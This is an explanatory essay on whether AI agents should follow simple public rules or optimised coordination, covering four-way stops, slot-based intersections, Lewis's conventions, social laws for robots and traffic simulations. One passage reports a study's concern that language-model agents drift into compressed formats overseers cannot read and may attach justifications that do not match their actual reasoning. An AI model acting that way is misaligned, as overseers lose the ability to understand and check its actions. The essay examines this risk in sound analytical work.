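# Should AI agents follow simple public rules when optimised coordination performs better?

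## What the choice is

Multi-agent coordination means getting several decision-makers who share a space or a task to act in ways that fit together. On roads, in the air and in offices, some of those decision-makers are now AI agents, which are programs that choose and carry out actions towards a goal with little supervision. Their designers can have them follow a few public rules that anyone can learn, or use training, search or a central planner to find whatever joint behaviour scores best and accept that people may be unable to understand it. The question is when agents should have to follow the rules even though doing so lowers performance.

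At an American four-way stop where two single-lane roads cross, every driver stops at the line and whoever arrived first goes first. If two cars arrive together, the driver on the left yields to the one on the right. A learner picks up these rules in an afternoon. A pedestrian can use them too, because the cars in front of her have stopped and she can see the order in which they leave.

*Revisiting Street Intersections Using Slot-Based Systems* (Tachet, Santi and colleagues, 2016) analyses an intersection with no stop signs or human drivers. Each approaching car radios its earliest possible arrival time to a central computer, which sends back a time slot, and the car adjusts its speed to meet it. In the higher-capacity version, the computer collects requests in batches and reorders them, so that cars from the same road cross as a group and some go ahead of cars that asked earlier. *LIDSA*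 (2026), a paper on a newer controller, describes Dresner and Stone's Autonomous Intersection Management as among the first designs of this kind. Santi told MIT News that the gain comes from a steady flow at a middle speed, not from faster driving. A pedestrian at the kerb receives none of the radio messages. The gaps between cars are not planned for her, and she cannot tell when the next usable one will come.

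### Conventions and public rules

Both arrangements solve what game theorists call a coordination problem, a situation in which people can fit their actions together in several ways that benefit everyone. The simplest case on the road is two drivers approaching each other. If both keep right or both keep left, they pass and each gets a payoff of 1. If one keeps right and the other left, they collide and each gets 0. When both keep to the same side, neither gains by switching alone, so each matched outcome is a Nash equilibrium, and the two equilibria have equal payoffs.

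The philosopher David Lewis built his account of convention on such cases in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) sets it out, a regularity in how a population behaves in a recurring situation is a convention when the following hold. Driving on the right fits each clause:

1. Everyone conforms: all drive on the right.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
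3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences over the possible combinations of actions. Nobody wants a collision.
4. Everyone prefers that everyone conform, provided that at least all but one do.
5. Some incompatible alternative exists, here driving on the left, and everyone would prefer that everyone follow it if at least all but one did.

All of this must also be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The fourth clause is stronger than the condition for a Nash equilibrium. A driver who keeps right has reason to continue, and she also wants the last remaining driver to do the same. The fifth clause reflects the fact that conventions are arbitrary. Lewis's final version allows occasional exceptions.

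This is still arguably the received view in philosophy, according to *Convention for One* (2026), although critics have disputed nearly every clause. Margaret Gilbert objected that people *ought* to follow a convention, whereas Lewis's definition mentions only behaviour, expectations and preferences. Lewis had anticipated this objection, arguing that conventions tend to become norms because someone who deviates acts against both her own preferences and other people's, and they will reproach her for it. Other philosophers hold that arbitrariness comes in degrees, and the four-way stop supports their view. Yielding to the right is arbitrary, since yielding to the left would work as well, but keeping out of the crossing while another car is in it is hardly arbitrary. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) includes a practical test for arbitrariness, which is whether a different but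 equivalent signal could replace the one in use, or whether two symmetric players could swap roles.

Brian Skyrms and Peter Vanderschraaf widened Lewis's account to cover conventions that rest on a shared signal, such as obeying a traffic light. These are called correlated equilibria. In the encyclopedia's example, two friends want to dine together but prefer different restaurants. Each can expect a payoff of 2/3 if they pick separately at random, and 3/2 if one coin toss decides for both. The slot computer at the radio-run crossing does the same job as the coin or the traffic light, but only the cars receive its slots, whereas everyone on the corner can see a traffic light.

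Agents can have conventions that outsiders have no way to look up. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions*, compared people and trained agents at Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards but their own and give each other limited hints. They measured how much less often played cards failed than the literal content of the hints would predict, and attributed the difference to conventions. The difference was about 26 percentage points for the human players and about 22 for the agents that relied on conventions most. The human players belonged to a community that publishes and teaches its conventions, while the agents acquired theirs in training, without a written rulebook.

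A public rule is a written convention or law that is open to everyone it affects and short enough to learn, so publication alone does not make one. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues for plain-language rulebooks, stable versions with change logs and a single public register, because ordinary people need to form stable expectations and act on them. Optimised coordination is joint behaviour found through training, search or central planning that maximises a performance score. It is often opaque, meaning that the people affected or in charge cannot understand it from outside in the time they have, though it need not be secret or complicated.

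Opacity in this sense depends on who is trying to understand the system and how much time they have. The slot schedule is opaque to the pedestrian, who has a few seconds, but an engineer with the logs and an afternoon could explain every slot. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats the complexity of government in a similar way, as a mismatch between what agencies do and the time and capacity of those who oversee them, and proposes AI tools that would make government easier to understand. Such tools might help a regulator a good deal, but they would help the pedestrian only if they worked at the kerb within those few seconds.

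### Legibility, predictability and simplicity

People often ask for machines they can "understand", but the word covers several properties that don't always occur together. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) reported in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* that two of these, legibility and predictability, can contradict each other, and Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) treated the subject more fully in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*. Legible motion lets an observer "quickly and confidently infer the correct goal", while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect.

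Their everyday example is handwriting. People write carefully when they want others to read their writing, but fall back on habit in a diary. A friend who opens the diary may struggle to read the scrawl, even though it is predictable because the friend expects it. In the robot version, an arm reaches for a green object with a red one close by. People would expect an arm going for the green object to reach straight for it, but for much of the way the same movement would also suit the red one. If the arm bends away from the red object, its goal becomes clear early, but the path is no longer the expected one.

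The mathematics rests on the assumption that observers expect efficient movement. Each path has a penalty, such as its length, and its predictability score is exp(−penalty). For legibility, the observer applies Bayes's rule to the part of the path seen so far. In a simplified form, the probability of that part given a goal is proportional to exp(−detour), where the detour is the extra penalty for having come this way instead of going straight to that goal.

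This example of the trade-off uses invented numbers. Both objects are equally likely targets at the start. Partway along the straight reach, the detour is 0 for green and only 0.1 for red, so the observer gives green a probability of 1/(1 + e^−0.1), about 52 per cent. If the arm swings wide, the detour might be 0.5 for green and 2.5 for red. The probability of green then rises to 1/(1 + e^−2), about 88 per cent, but the predictability score falls to about 61 per cent of the straight reach's score.

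At the four-way stop, a turn indicator makes a car legible because it shows where the car is going. The stopping rule makes the car predictable, because anyone who knows that it is going straight on also knows that it will stop first and wait its turn.

A policy can be simple to state but hard for an onlooker to work out. Tachet and colleagues also analysed a version of their crossing where cars cross in the order they asked. Because the cars ask by radio, a person on the pavement could watch for an hour without working out the rule. Agents can also be trained to behave in ways that are easy to read, even when nobody could state their policy as a rule. *Teammates, Am I Clear?* (Faria, Melo and Paiva, 2025) extended legibility from robot arms to teams of agents trained with deep neural networks. In its illustration, an agent on its way to a golden apple keeps as far as possible from all the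 other apples, even though the most efficient route passes close to several of them.

### Who has to understand, and what they need

How much any of these properties matters depends on who is looking.

| Who | At the crossing | What they need | Time they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Drivers, cyclists, cars from other manufacturers | To foresee the others' next moves and know when their own turn comes | Seconds, after some training |
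| Bystanders | Pedestrians, children, residents | To judge from the street alone where the cars are going and whether it is safe to step out | Seconds, with no training or equipment |
| Overseers | The operator, the city's traffic office, a safety regulator | To see whether the agents are staying within bounds, and to correct or stop them | Seconds for an emergency stop, months for a review |
| Courts | Judges, with investigators and insurers | A record of what happened and a standard to hold it against | Months or years |

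*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), written by more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, has a similar list in its companion report on AI agents: deployers, operators, users and affected outsiders. It also distinguishes auditable agents, which leave enough of a record for someone to reconstruct their actions, from legible ones, whose actions people can understand. Legibility is broader here than in robotics and covers plans and reasoning as well as goals. An audit trail gives a court a starting point but is no use to a pedestrian. Overseers are somewhere between the two because, as the same report notes, people cannot approve every step of a long chain of actions and have to concentrate on chosen checkpoints.

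Courts and the people who come before them also need decisions to be contestable, which means that an affected person can challenge a decision by pointing to a standard it should have met, and get it changed. Article 86 of the European Union's AI Act partly meets this need by giving people affected by certain AI-based decisions a right to an explanation of "the main elements of the decision taken", but an explanation does not itself provide a standard. A driver who is cut off at a four-way stop can name the rule the other driver broke, but a passenger whose car waits while later arrivals go through the radio-run crossing has no such rule to cite, because the scheme is designed to serve cars out of order. She could challenge the decision only if the city had also published a standard such as a maximum wait.

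Everyone in the table has a stake in robustness, meaning that coordination still works acceptably when partners, conditions or components differ from those the designers planned for. A four-way stop needs no radio or shared software, and it works for a driver from out of town. Optimised schemes can be more brittle. Fukushima and Puphal note that Hanabi agents which score well together fail with partners from a separate training run. Designers can plan for some surprises. In *Handling Pedestrian Uncertainty in Coordinating Autonomous Vehicles at Signal-Free Intersections*, Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos (2025) start from optimised paths through a crossing. When a car's sensors detect an unexpected pedestrian, that car enters an emergency mode to stay out of an unsafe zone around the pedestrian, and the system replans the paths of all the other cars. They tested this in simulation.

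### When the choice arises

The choice arises only when optimised coordination outperforms the best simple public rule on the same task. The difference in performance is the efficiency gap. If the gap is zero, the agents lose no performance by following the rule and may as well do so.

The size of the gap depends on what researchers measure and whom they include in their models. In the analysis by Tachet and colleagues, reordered batches had up to twice the capacity of a fixed-cycle traffic light, while plain first-come-first-served slots barely beat the light on capacity, though they cut delays sharply. The main model includes vehicles but no pedestrians. In a release carried by Asian Scientist as *Slot Intersections Could Mean The Death Of Traffic Lights*, the Singapore-MIT research alliance said such crossings could easily accommodate pedestrians and bicycles. Nine years later, Tzortzoglou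 and Malikopoulos wrote that research on coordinating automated vehicles often neglects the uncertainty pedestrians bring, and that they knew of no earlier method for handling unexpected pedestrians at signal-free crossings. According to a figure they cite, 16 per cent of pedestrian deaths in 2022 happened at intersections. The measured gap may well shrink once models include pedestrians.

Sometimes agents can behave clearly without losing performance. In simulations by Faria and colleagues, a leader agent had to show a follower agent which item to collect next. Pairs with a legible leader, one whose actions made the intended item clear, finished as fast as, or faster than, pairs whose leader followed the optimal policy.

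The choice arises with agents built on language models as well as with vehicles. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes how these agents may drift from ordinary language towards compressed formats that work better for them but that people cannot read without special tools. The study's term for this is "legibility collapse". Pressure for efficiency is enough to cause it, even if no one intends it.

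### Four positions

Where optimised coordination does perform better, one answer is that agents should still always follow simple rules. People can then rely on a rule without checking whether an exception applies, and each exception is one more thing for them to learn. Those who hold this view accept the lost capacity, even at three in the morning when nobody is around.

Others would regulate only outcomes. A city might, for example, set limits on crashes and waiting times and leave the method to the engineers. People want to get over a crossing safely and quickly, and a fixed rule may keep a method in use after better technology becomes available. This position relies on the authorities being able to measure the outcomes that matter before too much harm has occurred.

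A compromise lets agents be complex inside as long as what they show is simple. The cars could follow any schedule if the crossing also gave pedestrians an ordinary, accurate walk signal. Reid and colleagues similarly suggest that a language-model agent whose working format is unreadable should have to attach a justification that a human overseer can read. They add that the justification may not match the agent's actual reasoning, so the compromise depends on some way of checking what agents show against how they work inside. They leave open whether every action has to be legible, or whether tools for interpreting actions or purpose-made summaries would be enough.

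The remaining position is that the rules bind wherever people are present, and agents may optimise freely among themselves everywhere else. A closed freight yard could run on radio slots while the street outside kept its stop signs. Tzortzoglou and Malikopoulos cite a mixed design by Niels and colleagues, which reserves signal phases for pedestrians within a larger optimisation of the traffic. Their own emergency mode also depends on whether people are present, but when a pedestrian appears, a safety constraint inside the controller takes over, not a rule she could have learned. Supporters of this position must decide how the agents will detect people, and how much warning people get at the edge of a zone where the public rules no longer hold.

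## What game theory proves about simple rules

Each of these positions depends on how much a simple rule reduces performance. Researchers can prove an answer in models small enough to analyse on paper, at least for agents that all obey the rule. Computer scientists began studying this question in the early 1990s with robots in mind. *On social laws for artificial agent societies* (Shoham and Tennenholtz, 1995) mentions a Stanford project that aimed to put 100 or so mobile robots in one building, with members of the department each programming their own. Nobody could expect a single programmer to plan every robot's movements, and robots with no plan might have to negotiate at every step. The paper proposes social laws as a middle way. A social law is a restriction on every agent's actions that designers set before the agents act.

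### What a law takes away and gives back

Suppose the law requires robots to keep to the right of the path. They lose the use of the left side, but they never meet head-on. In general, a stricter law gives each agent more to rely on when it plans but fewer actions to choose from. If the law dictates every move, a single programmer is again controlling all the robots. If it forbids nothing, the robots have to resolve each conflict as it arises.

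A law can also make new plans possible. *Artificial Social Systems*, by Moses and Tennenholtz, gives the example of a crossroads that a waiting agent may enter at any moment. No other agent then has a plan that is certain to get it across safely, but such plans may exist once a law forbids some of those moves. A law that is too strict removes those plans again. *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems* (Fitoussi and Tennenholtz, 2000) considers the law "enter only if the crossing road is free", which prevents collisions but may leave two agents on different roads waiting for each other forever. Moses and Tennenholtz call the search for the right balance the golden mean problem.

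The four-way stop has a gap of this kind. If four cars arrive together, each must yield to the car on its right, so under that rule alone none can go. Human drivers resolve this by waving someone through or edging forward, which robots cannot do unless someone has programmed them to.

Finding a good law is NP-complete in the general models of both papers, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Moses and Tennenholtz are fairly optimistic, because designers have far more time before the system starts than the agents have while it runs, and checking a proposed law, together with the plans that agents would use under it, is quick. Search and heavy computation can therefore help people find rules as well as replace them, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that the resulting rules will be short.

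### Robots on a grid

Shoham and Tennenholtz calculated how much time particular laws add to robots' journeys on a grid with n rows and n columns, like the aisles of a warehouse. In each time step a robot moves to a neighbouring point or stays where it is, and two robots at the same point count as a collision. The first move after a stop takes longer than an ordinary move, c steps instead of one. Robots receive destinations at random times and plan their own routes.

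If the robots cannot sense one another, one safe law makes them all move constantly along the same closed path, which winds right along one row and left along the next, then returns up the last column. They move at the same speed, so none catches up with another. A person could learn this law in a minute. But the path runs through all n² points, so when n = 100, a robot has to travel 9,999 steps to reach the point just behind it, compared with one step on an empty grid with no law.

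The more efficient law assumes that a robot can detect others up to one point away. It resembles a town's one-way system:

1. The designers lay a coarse grid of main roads over the fine one. The blocks between the roads measure 2m by 2m points, where m is the number of robots.
2. Main roads are one-way, and neighbouring parallel roads run in opposite directions.
3. At a junction, the first robot to arrive goes first. If two arrive together, the one travelling along a column has priority.
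4. A robot may turn only a small fixed number of times before it leaves the main roads.
5. Inside a block, a robot enters at a set point and drives along the lowest inner row. When it reaches the end, or finds another robot in front of it, it stops and waits for slightly more than 2n steps. It then takes a route of exactly 4m − 2 steps to another set point, visiting its destination on the way, and leaves by a prescribed path.

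Under this law, a robot that could reach its goal in t steps alone can reach it in t + 2n + o(n) steps, where the remainder o(n) becomes negligible compared with n as the grid grows. For n = 100 and a goal 100 steps away, the total is 300 steps plus the remainder. The robot spends most of the delay waiting inside the block, where it can switch off its engine, so it uses little more energy than it would alone. If restarting uses little energy, the designers can drop the wait. With c = 1.5, the same trip then takes about 150 steps.

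These figures also limit how much time optimised coordination could save, although the paper does not make the comparison. No scheme can get a robot to its goal faster than it would travel on an empty grid, so even a perfect central planner could save at most 200 steps plus the remainder on this trip, or about 50 steps if restarting adds little delay.

However, the proof makes a demanding assumption, that the number of robots, m, grows no faster than a constant times √n. If the constant is 1, a grid of 10,000 points has only ten robots and is almost empty. The theorem does not settle what happens when the grid is crowded. Tachet and colleagues' calculated gains for their radio-run crossing were largely in capacity, which matters when the road is full. The remainder is also not negligible on a grid of this size, since the last route through a block alone takes 38 steps.

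Shoham and Tennenholtz concede that their law "might seem strange at first", particularly the clause about movement inside the blocks. That clause is the only part without a counterpart in everyday traffic, and their results depend on it. A visitor who knows about one-way streets would understand most of what the robots do, but might well report a breakdown if they saw one parked at the end of an aisle for 200 steps with nothing in front of it.

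The same paper contains a law that delays robots much less. Each robot starts near the bottom right corner, takes any shortest route to the top left corner, and returns round the edge. The robots need no sensors and never stop. A lap of an n by n grid takes about 4n steps, so on the 100 by 100 grid a robot can reach any one goal within 400 steps of starting a lap, and the law allows up to 99 robots. A robot with several goals may need more than one lap. Compared with the snake, this law cuts the worst case from almost 10,000 steps to about 400 with no extra equipment. Judging simple rules by the snake alone would therefore greatly overestimate how much they slow robots down.

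### Freedom and simplicity

Often several laws would do the job. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz proposed ways to choose among them, starting from three definitions:

- A law is useful if, as long as everyone obeys, the agents stay safe and each has a lawful way to reach each of its goals, whatever the others lawfully do.
- A useful law is minimal if the designers could not lift any of its prohibitions, without adding new ones, and still have a useful law.
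- A law is simple if no other useful law lets agents make do with coarser distinctions. To compare two laws, group together all the situations in which a law permits the same actions. If one law's groups result from merging the other's, it is the simpler of the two.

The main example is a ring of stations with robots moving between them. Each robot can see whether the two stations ahead of it and the two behind it are occupied. One useful law is that every robot always moves clockwise. On a ring of 12 stations, a robot that wants to reach the station just behind it must take 11 steps. The law is as simple as possible, because a robot does the same thing in every situation and doesn't need to look at anything. It is not minimal, since a robot with nobody directly behind it could safely stay put.

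The minimal law has two clauses. A robot may not stay put if another robot is directly behind it, and it may move backwards only if both stations behind it are free. When both are free, a robot can now reach the station behind it in one step. Its guaranteed time is no better than before, because on a busy ring those two stations may never be free at the same time.

No law on the ring is both simple and minimal. If a law requires robots to tell situations apart, "always move clockwise" is simpler and just as useful. A simple law must therefore permit the same actions in every situation. If it permits two, such as staying and moving clockwise, one robot may stay while the robot behind drives into it. A useful simple law can therefore permit only one action. That law isn't minimal, because the designers could relax it by letting a robot stay put when no other is about to move into its station.

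On the grid, one law related to the law with laps offers both freedom and simplicity. Robots go right along the bottom row, left along the top row, down the leftmost column and up the column next to it. At almost all other points they may choose between up and left. They never collide there because every permitted move takes a robot exactly one step farther from the bottom right corner, so two robots that start at different distances from it stay at different distances. The law works for up to 4(n − 1) robots, which is 396 for n = 100. Whether freedom and simplicity conflict therefore depends on the space as well as on the designers' skill.

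A rule is simpler in this sense when the agent has to distinguish fewer situations to follow it. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz wanted robots with poor or faulty sensors to be able to obey the law, and they mention faster learning only as a likely side benefit. Their everyday example is overtaking on a country road. The usual rule lets drivers overtake when nothing is coming, so they have to be able to see oncoming traffic. At night with weak headlamps, a ban on overtaking would be simpler to obey.

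A human observer may judge simplicity differently. In another of their examples, robots follow a snake-like path and have to turn at the corners. Replacing every left turn with three right turns makes the law simpler by their definition, because the robots then need two kinds of action instead of three. But someone watching would see a robot start to turn right and end up facing left.

A minimal law can also make robots harder for onlookers to predict. A person beside the ring can foresee every move under the clockwise law, but under the minimal law she has to look two stations back to work out what a robot may do, and even then it may have three options. The grid law is better for her. She cannot tell whether a robot in the interior will go up or left, but if she is standing just to its right, she knows it will not come her way.

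More freedom can make a rule longer, too. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz also studied a group of programs that must all hold the same value, 0 or 1, by a deadline. Under the short law, an appointed "general" broadcasts a value in the first round and the rest copy it. The minimal law, which restricts the programs less, lets any program send the first message, but any message a program sends before receiving one must contain its own starting value. The general sends a message just before the deadline if no other program has, and all the programs adopt the majority value among the first messages to arrive. Programs can easily follow the longer law, but people who must learn a rule might prefer the shorter one, even though it gives the programs less freedom.

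### Rules that self-interested agents keep

All these guarantees assume that agents obey the rules, and Shoham and Tennenholtz left open how much damage a few rogue agents could do. The question matters more when the agents belong to rival owners. In *On stable social laws and qualitative equilibria*, Tennenholtz (1998) analysed agents that maximise their worst-case payoff, as a contractor might after promising a customer a certain result. A law is stable if neither agent can guarantee itself a higher payoff by breaking it while the other obeys, and if every action the law permits an agent guarantees that agent the same payoff. A rule to keep right is stable in this sense.

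A law that leaves agents some choice can be stable even when no exact instruction is. Tennenholtz gives the example of two investors with four options, A, B, C and D. Both do reasonably well if they stay with A and B. But if a convention assigns A to the first investor, the second can do better with D, and if it assigns B, the second can do better with C. The law "use only A or B" removes the temptation to deviate because the second investor no longer knows which option the first will pick. D may lose if the first picks B, and C may lose if the first picks A.

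The example is evidence against rules that fix every move. A completely predictable agent may be open to exploitation, as in the game of chicken, where a driver who is sure to swerve has to give way every time. But agents need not be opaque. The investors' law is public and very short, yet it leaves each investor uncertain enough about what the other will do. It is also easy to police, because an overseer can see whether someone used C. An instruction to choose at random is harder to enforce because, as Tennenholtz points out, outsiders usually cannot check whether someone really tossed a coin.

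Some encounters have no stable law. Tennenholtz proved this with a two-by-two game in which one agent gains by matching the other's choice and the other gains by avoiding a match, as in a chase. Whatever the law prescribes, one of them has a reason to break it. To get obedience, a designer has to change the payoffs, for instance with fines.

### Why a worse convention can last

A rule may be stable and still be poor, because once people expect it, anyone who tries something better alone may lose out. For example, drivers approaching a lane closure can either merge early or use both lanes and take turns at the end. The invented payoffs below assume that everyone does best when all merge late, but that early mergers shut out a driver who tries to merge late alone.

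| Your choice | Other driver merges early | Other driver merges late |
|---|---|---|
| Merge early | 4 | 3 |
| Merge late | 0 | 5 |

If a share p of the other drivers merge late, a driver gets an average of 5p by merging late and 4 − p by merging early. Merging late is better only when p is above two-thirds. If almost everyone merges early, the first few drivers to merge late will do badly and go back to merging early, even though all drivers would be better off if they switched together.

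In theory, chance can eventually switch a population from one convention to another. Mailath, Kandori and Rob (1993), in *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games*, studied populations that gradually adopt whatever is currently succeeding but keep making occasional mistakes. These mistakes drastically reduce the number of equilibria that can last. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, explains the process using a model in which people see only part of what others have done and usually choose the best reply to it, but occasionally do something else. When such deviations are rare, the population spends nearly all its time, in the very long run, at the convention that is hardest to dislodge.

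In the merging game, more than two-thirds of the drivers would have to deviate together to dislodge early merging, but just over a third could dislodge late merging. Early merging, the worse convention, is therefore favoured in the long run. Game theorists call it risk-dominant because it is the better choice for a driver who thinks the others are equally likely to merge early or late. Young notes that the risk-dominant convention need not be best for everybody.

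The result depends on what happens when people fail to match. If both drivers got 0 whenever their choices differed, late merging would be the better choice once more than four-ninths of the others did it, and the better convention would be favoured in the long run. Young (1996), in *Social Coordination and Social Change*, proved that in pure coordination games, where people who fail to agree gain nothing, the conventions that survive are efficient, in the sense that no alternative would give every group more. In the merging game, the early merger still gets 3 from a mismatch while the late merger gets nothing, so the old habit of merging early persists.

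The long run can also be too long to matter in practice. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) cites Ellison's finding that random errors may take an "incredibly long" time to move a population from one convention to another, though less time if the population can move in small steps. It also cites Bergin and Lipman's result that any stable convention can prevail if the error rates are chosen suitably, so predictions about which convention will prevail depend on assumptions about how people make mistakes.

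It is easier to show that conventions can outlast the reasons for them. *The Economics of Convention* (Young, 1996) gives the example of retirement in the United States. A change in the law in the early 1960s made expected benefits about the same for anyone retiring between 62 and 65, yet the number of people retiring at exactly 65 stayed unusually high until well into the 1990s. Rail gauges are a more expensive example. According to the paper, New South Wales and Victoria used different gauges until recently, so every train between Sydney and Melbourne needed a mechanical switch at the border.

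Separate conventions can also arise solely because of who meets whom. Young describes an experiment by Centola and Baronchelli in which groups of 24 to 96 people were paired anonymously over 25 rounds. Partners earned money if they suggested the same name for a pictured face. When people met only their nearest neighbours on a ring, a typical group had split into five local naming conventions by the tenth round. One name had displaced all the others by round 24 when anyone could meet anyone. Fleets of vehicles that learn mostly from vehicles of the same kind could develop separate conventions in a similar way, and then fail to coordinate where they meet.

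This evidence supports both sides. A public rule can survive without being the best available, and a better scheme may never spread if cars adopt it one at a time. Legislators or standards bodies can overcome this by announcing a date on which everyone changes, but only if all the participants are able to follow the new scheme.

### How many people it takes to tip the balance

People cannot follow an opaque scheme, even if someone announces when it will start. How much this matters depends on how often machines meet people, as a small model with invented numbers illustrates.

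Start with everyone following the public rule, and count the performance of every meeting as 0. The machines then adopt an optimised scheme. When two machines meet, they gain g between them. When a machine meets a person, the two of them lose h between them, because the person misreads what the machine is doing. People make up a share q of the participants, and meetings are random and involve two participants. A fraction (1 − q)² of meetings are then between machines and a fraction 2q(1 − q) are mixed, so the average change per meeting is

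(1 − q)²g − 2q(1 − q)h.

Dividing by (1 − q) shows that the optimised scheme performs better only if (1 − q)g > 2qh, or equivalently q < g/(g + 2h). With g = 1 and h = 4, the threshold is q = 1/9, so the scheme does more harm than good once people make up more than about 11 per cent of participants, even though the rest are machines.

The machines' owners may judge the optimised scheme differently. Suppose that the person and the machine each bear half of h. The machines as a group then gain if (1 − q)g is greater than qh, which gives a threshold of q = 1/5. If people are 15 per cent of the participants, the owners gain less than people lose, but owners who looked only at their own fleets' performance would still adopt the scheme.

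Suppose the machines can recognise people and switch to the public rule when they meet one. If recognition is perfect and uses no resources, mixed meetings cause no loss and the optimised scheme performs better at any q below 1. If a machine mistakes a person for another machine with probability e, the scheme performs better only when (1 − q)g > 2qeh. The table gives the largest share of people at which this holds, with g = 1. The last column assumes that the harm from a misunderstanding is closer to that of a serious accident.

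| Chance of mistaking a person for a machine | Threshold if h = 4 | Threshold if h = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (no recognition) | 11% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 56% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 93% | 4.8% |
| 0% | No limit | No limit |

If mistakes cause only modest losses, the optimised scheme is still worth using even with mediocre recognition. But if a mistake can injure someone, the scheme is worth using only where there are few people, even when the recognition system is right 99 times in 100.

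Machines could instead recognise one another and treat everyone else as a person. *Efficiency in evolutionary games* analyses newcomers who carry a "secret handshake", a signal that doesn't lower their payoffs. They use the better convention with others who give the signal and the old one with everybody else. They can displace an inefficient convention because they always use the same convention as whoever they meet. In the merging example, they would merge late with each other and early with the rest. A handshake is also the safer default for traffic, since a machine that receives no signal follows the public rule.

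The model leaves out anyone who is affected by a meeting without taking part in it. Two cars may identify each other correctly and agree on a radio slot while a pedestrian is stepping out between them. Meetings are also not random, so q can vary by place. It may be 0 in a closed freight yard and well above any threshold in the street outside, so a citywide average would be wrong for both. A car that switches between two ways of driving also places a greater burden on the people around it, who can rely on the public rule only if they know that the car has noticed them.

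## What simulated traffic shows about the cost of simple rules

The grid theorems hold for robots with plenty of room, but optimised coordination promises the largest gains in crowded spaces. Researchers can measure the efficiency gap directly by simulating the same heavy traffic at a crossing under different rules. Most of this work models automated cars at road junctions, and in much of it the scheme that beats the traffic light also uses a very short rule, "first come, first served".

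### Reserving a path through the crossing

Dresner and Stone (2008), in *A Multiagent Approach to Autonomous Intersection Management*, put a program called an intersection manager at each crossing. An approaching car books its way across much as a traveller books a hotel room:

1. The car sends a request with its expected arrival time and speed, its size, how fast it can speed up and brake, and which way it wants to turn.
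2. The manager divides the crossing into a grid of tiles and simulates the car's path over them, moment by moment, with a safety margin. It first tries a path on which the car accelerates to full speed, then one at constant speed.
3. If both paths need a tile that another car has already reserved for the same moment, the manager refuses. The car slows down and, after a pause of up to half a second, may ask again.
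4. Otherwise the manager reserves the tiles and sends back a start time, an exit lane and limits on the car's acceleration.

No car may enter without a reservation. If a message gets lost, the car asks again and arrives a little later.

Cars and the manager exchange the same messages whatever rule the manager uses to settle conflicts, so a car can cross without knowing that rule. The manager could switch from first come, first served to a far more complex rule, or imitate a traffic light, and the cars would need no new software. This is the compromise of a simple interface with complex rules behind it, although only the cars benefit. For pedestrians, Dresner and Stone suggest ordinary push-button signals.

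The first simulations compared reservations with traffic lights at a crossing of single-lane roads, where every car went straight on and the speed limit was 25 metres a second (90 kilometres an hour). The heaviest traffic tested, about one car a second, exceeded the capacity of lights with cycles of 10, 30 and 50 seconds. Reservations that divided the intersection into a two-by-two grid of tiles added less than a tenth of a second to the average trip.

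On a larger crossing, with three lanes in each direction and one car in ten turning, the average delay under reservations never rose above about 0.35 seconds. A simulated stop sign added about 3 seconds to the minimum in light traffic, and the delay grew as traffic increased. A real stop sign would probably cause longer delays, because in the simulation the manager worked out by radio when each stopped car could safely go.

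Some everyday conventions did not increase delays in simulated traffic. Drivers normally turn left from the left lane and right from the right lane. When Dresner and Stone let automated cars turn from any lane, delays rose slightly, because turning cars travelled farther across the junction and through busier parts of it. Their model left out the lane changes that cars make before a junction, and including them might reverse the result.

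### How much of the gain needs optimisation

Tachet and colleagues analysed a slot-based crossing that makes it possible to separate the benefit of radio contact from the benefit of clever ordering. In their main model, two single-lane roads cross and every car goes straight on. A car can closely follow another from the same road, but a car from the other road has to leave a full stopping distance, which takes about 1.47 seconds longer. If the roads are equally busy and cars cross in the order they asked to, about half of them follow a car from the other road. These changeovers add an average of roughly 0.74 seconds per car.

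Letting cars from the same road cross in batches reduces the loss. As batches grow, changeovers become rare and capacity approaches that of a road with no crossing. In light traffic, batches shrink to a single car and the scheme becomes first come, first served. A cap on batch size keeps a busy road from shutting out a quiet one. Traffic lights also group cars, but each change of phase takes 5 to 8 seconds.

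| Cars arriving per second | Average delay, fixed-cycle light | First come, first served slots | Batched slots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5.45 s | 1.05 s | 0.95 s |
| 0.4 | 10.13 s | 2.12 s | 1.63 s |
| 0.49 | 99.76 s | 5.06 s | 2.57 s |

At each of these traffic levels, first come, first served saves 94 to 98 per cent as much time over the traffic light as batching does. Radio contact and precise speed control account for most of the reduction in delay and work with a rule anyone could learn, while optimising the order of vehicles mainly increases how much traffic the intersection can handle.

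The size of the efficiency gap therefore depends on whether first come, first served by radio counts as a simple public rule. If it does, the gap in this table is between 0.1 and 2.5 seconds per car. But a pedestrian cannot see which car asked first, so for her the best public rule in the comparison is the traffic light, and the gap grows to between 4.5 and 97 seconds. The top figure comes from a fixed-cycle light close to overload, and a light that adapted to traffic might have performed better.

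These results seem to hold in more than one simulator. *Basic Simulation Environment for Highly Customized Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Kinematic Scenarios* reports consistent results for the same kind of crossing rebuilt in a different simulator, with a limit of 650 to 750 cars an hour per lane. A central computer is not always necessary. In *An Unmanaged Intersection Protocol and Improved Intersection Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Dresner and Stone let cars negotiate directly and kept many of the benefits at crossings with low to moderate traffic.

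### When first come, first served loses to the traffic light

A rule that works well at one crossing may work badly across a network. Levin, Boyles and Patel (2016), in *Paradoxes of reservation-based intersection controls in traffic networks*, found cases in which traffic lights outperform reservations, both in theoretical examples and in models of real street networks. All the cars in their models are automated, and reservations are first come, first served.

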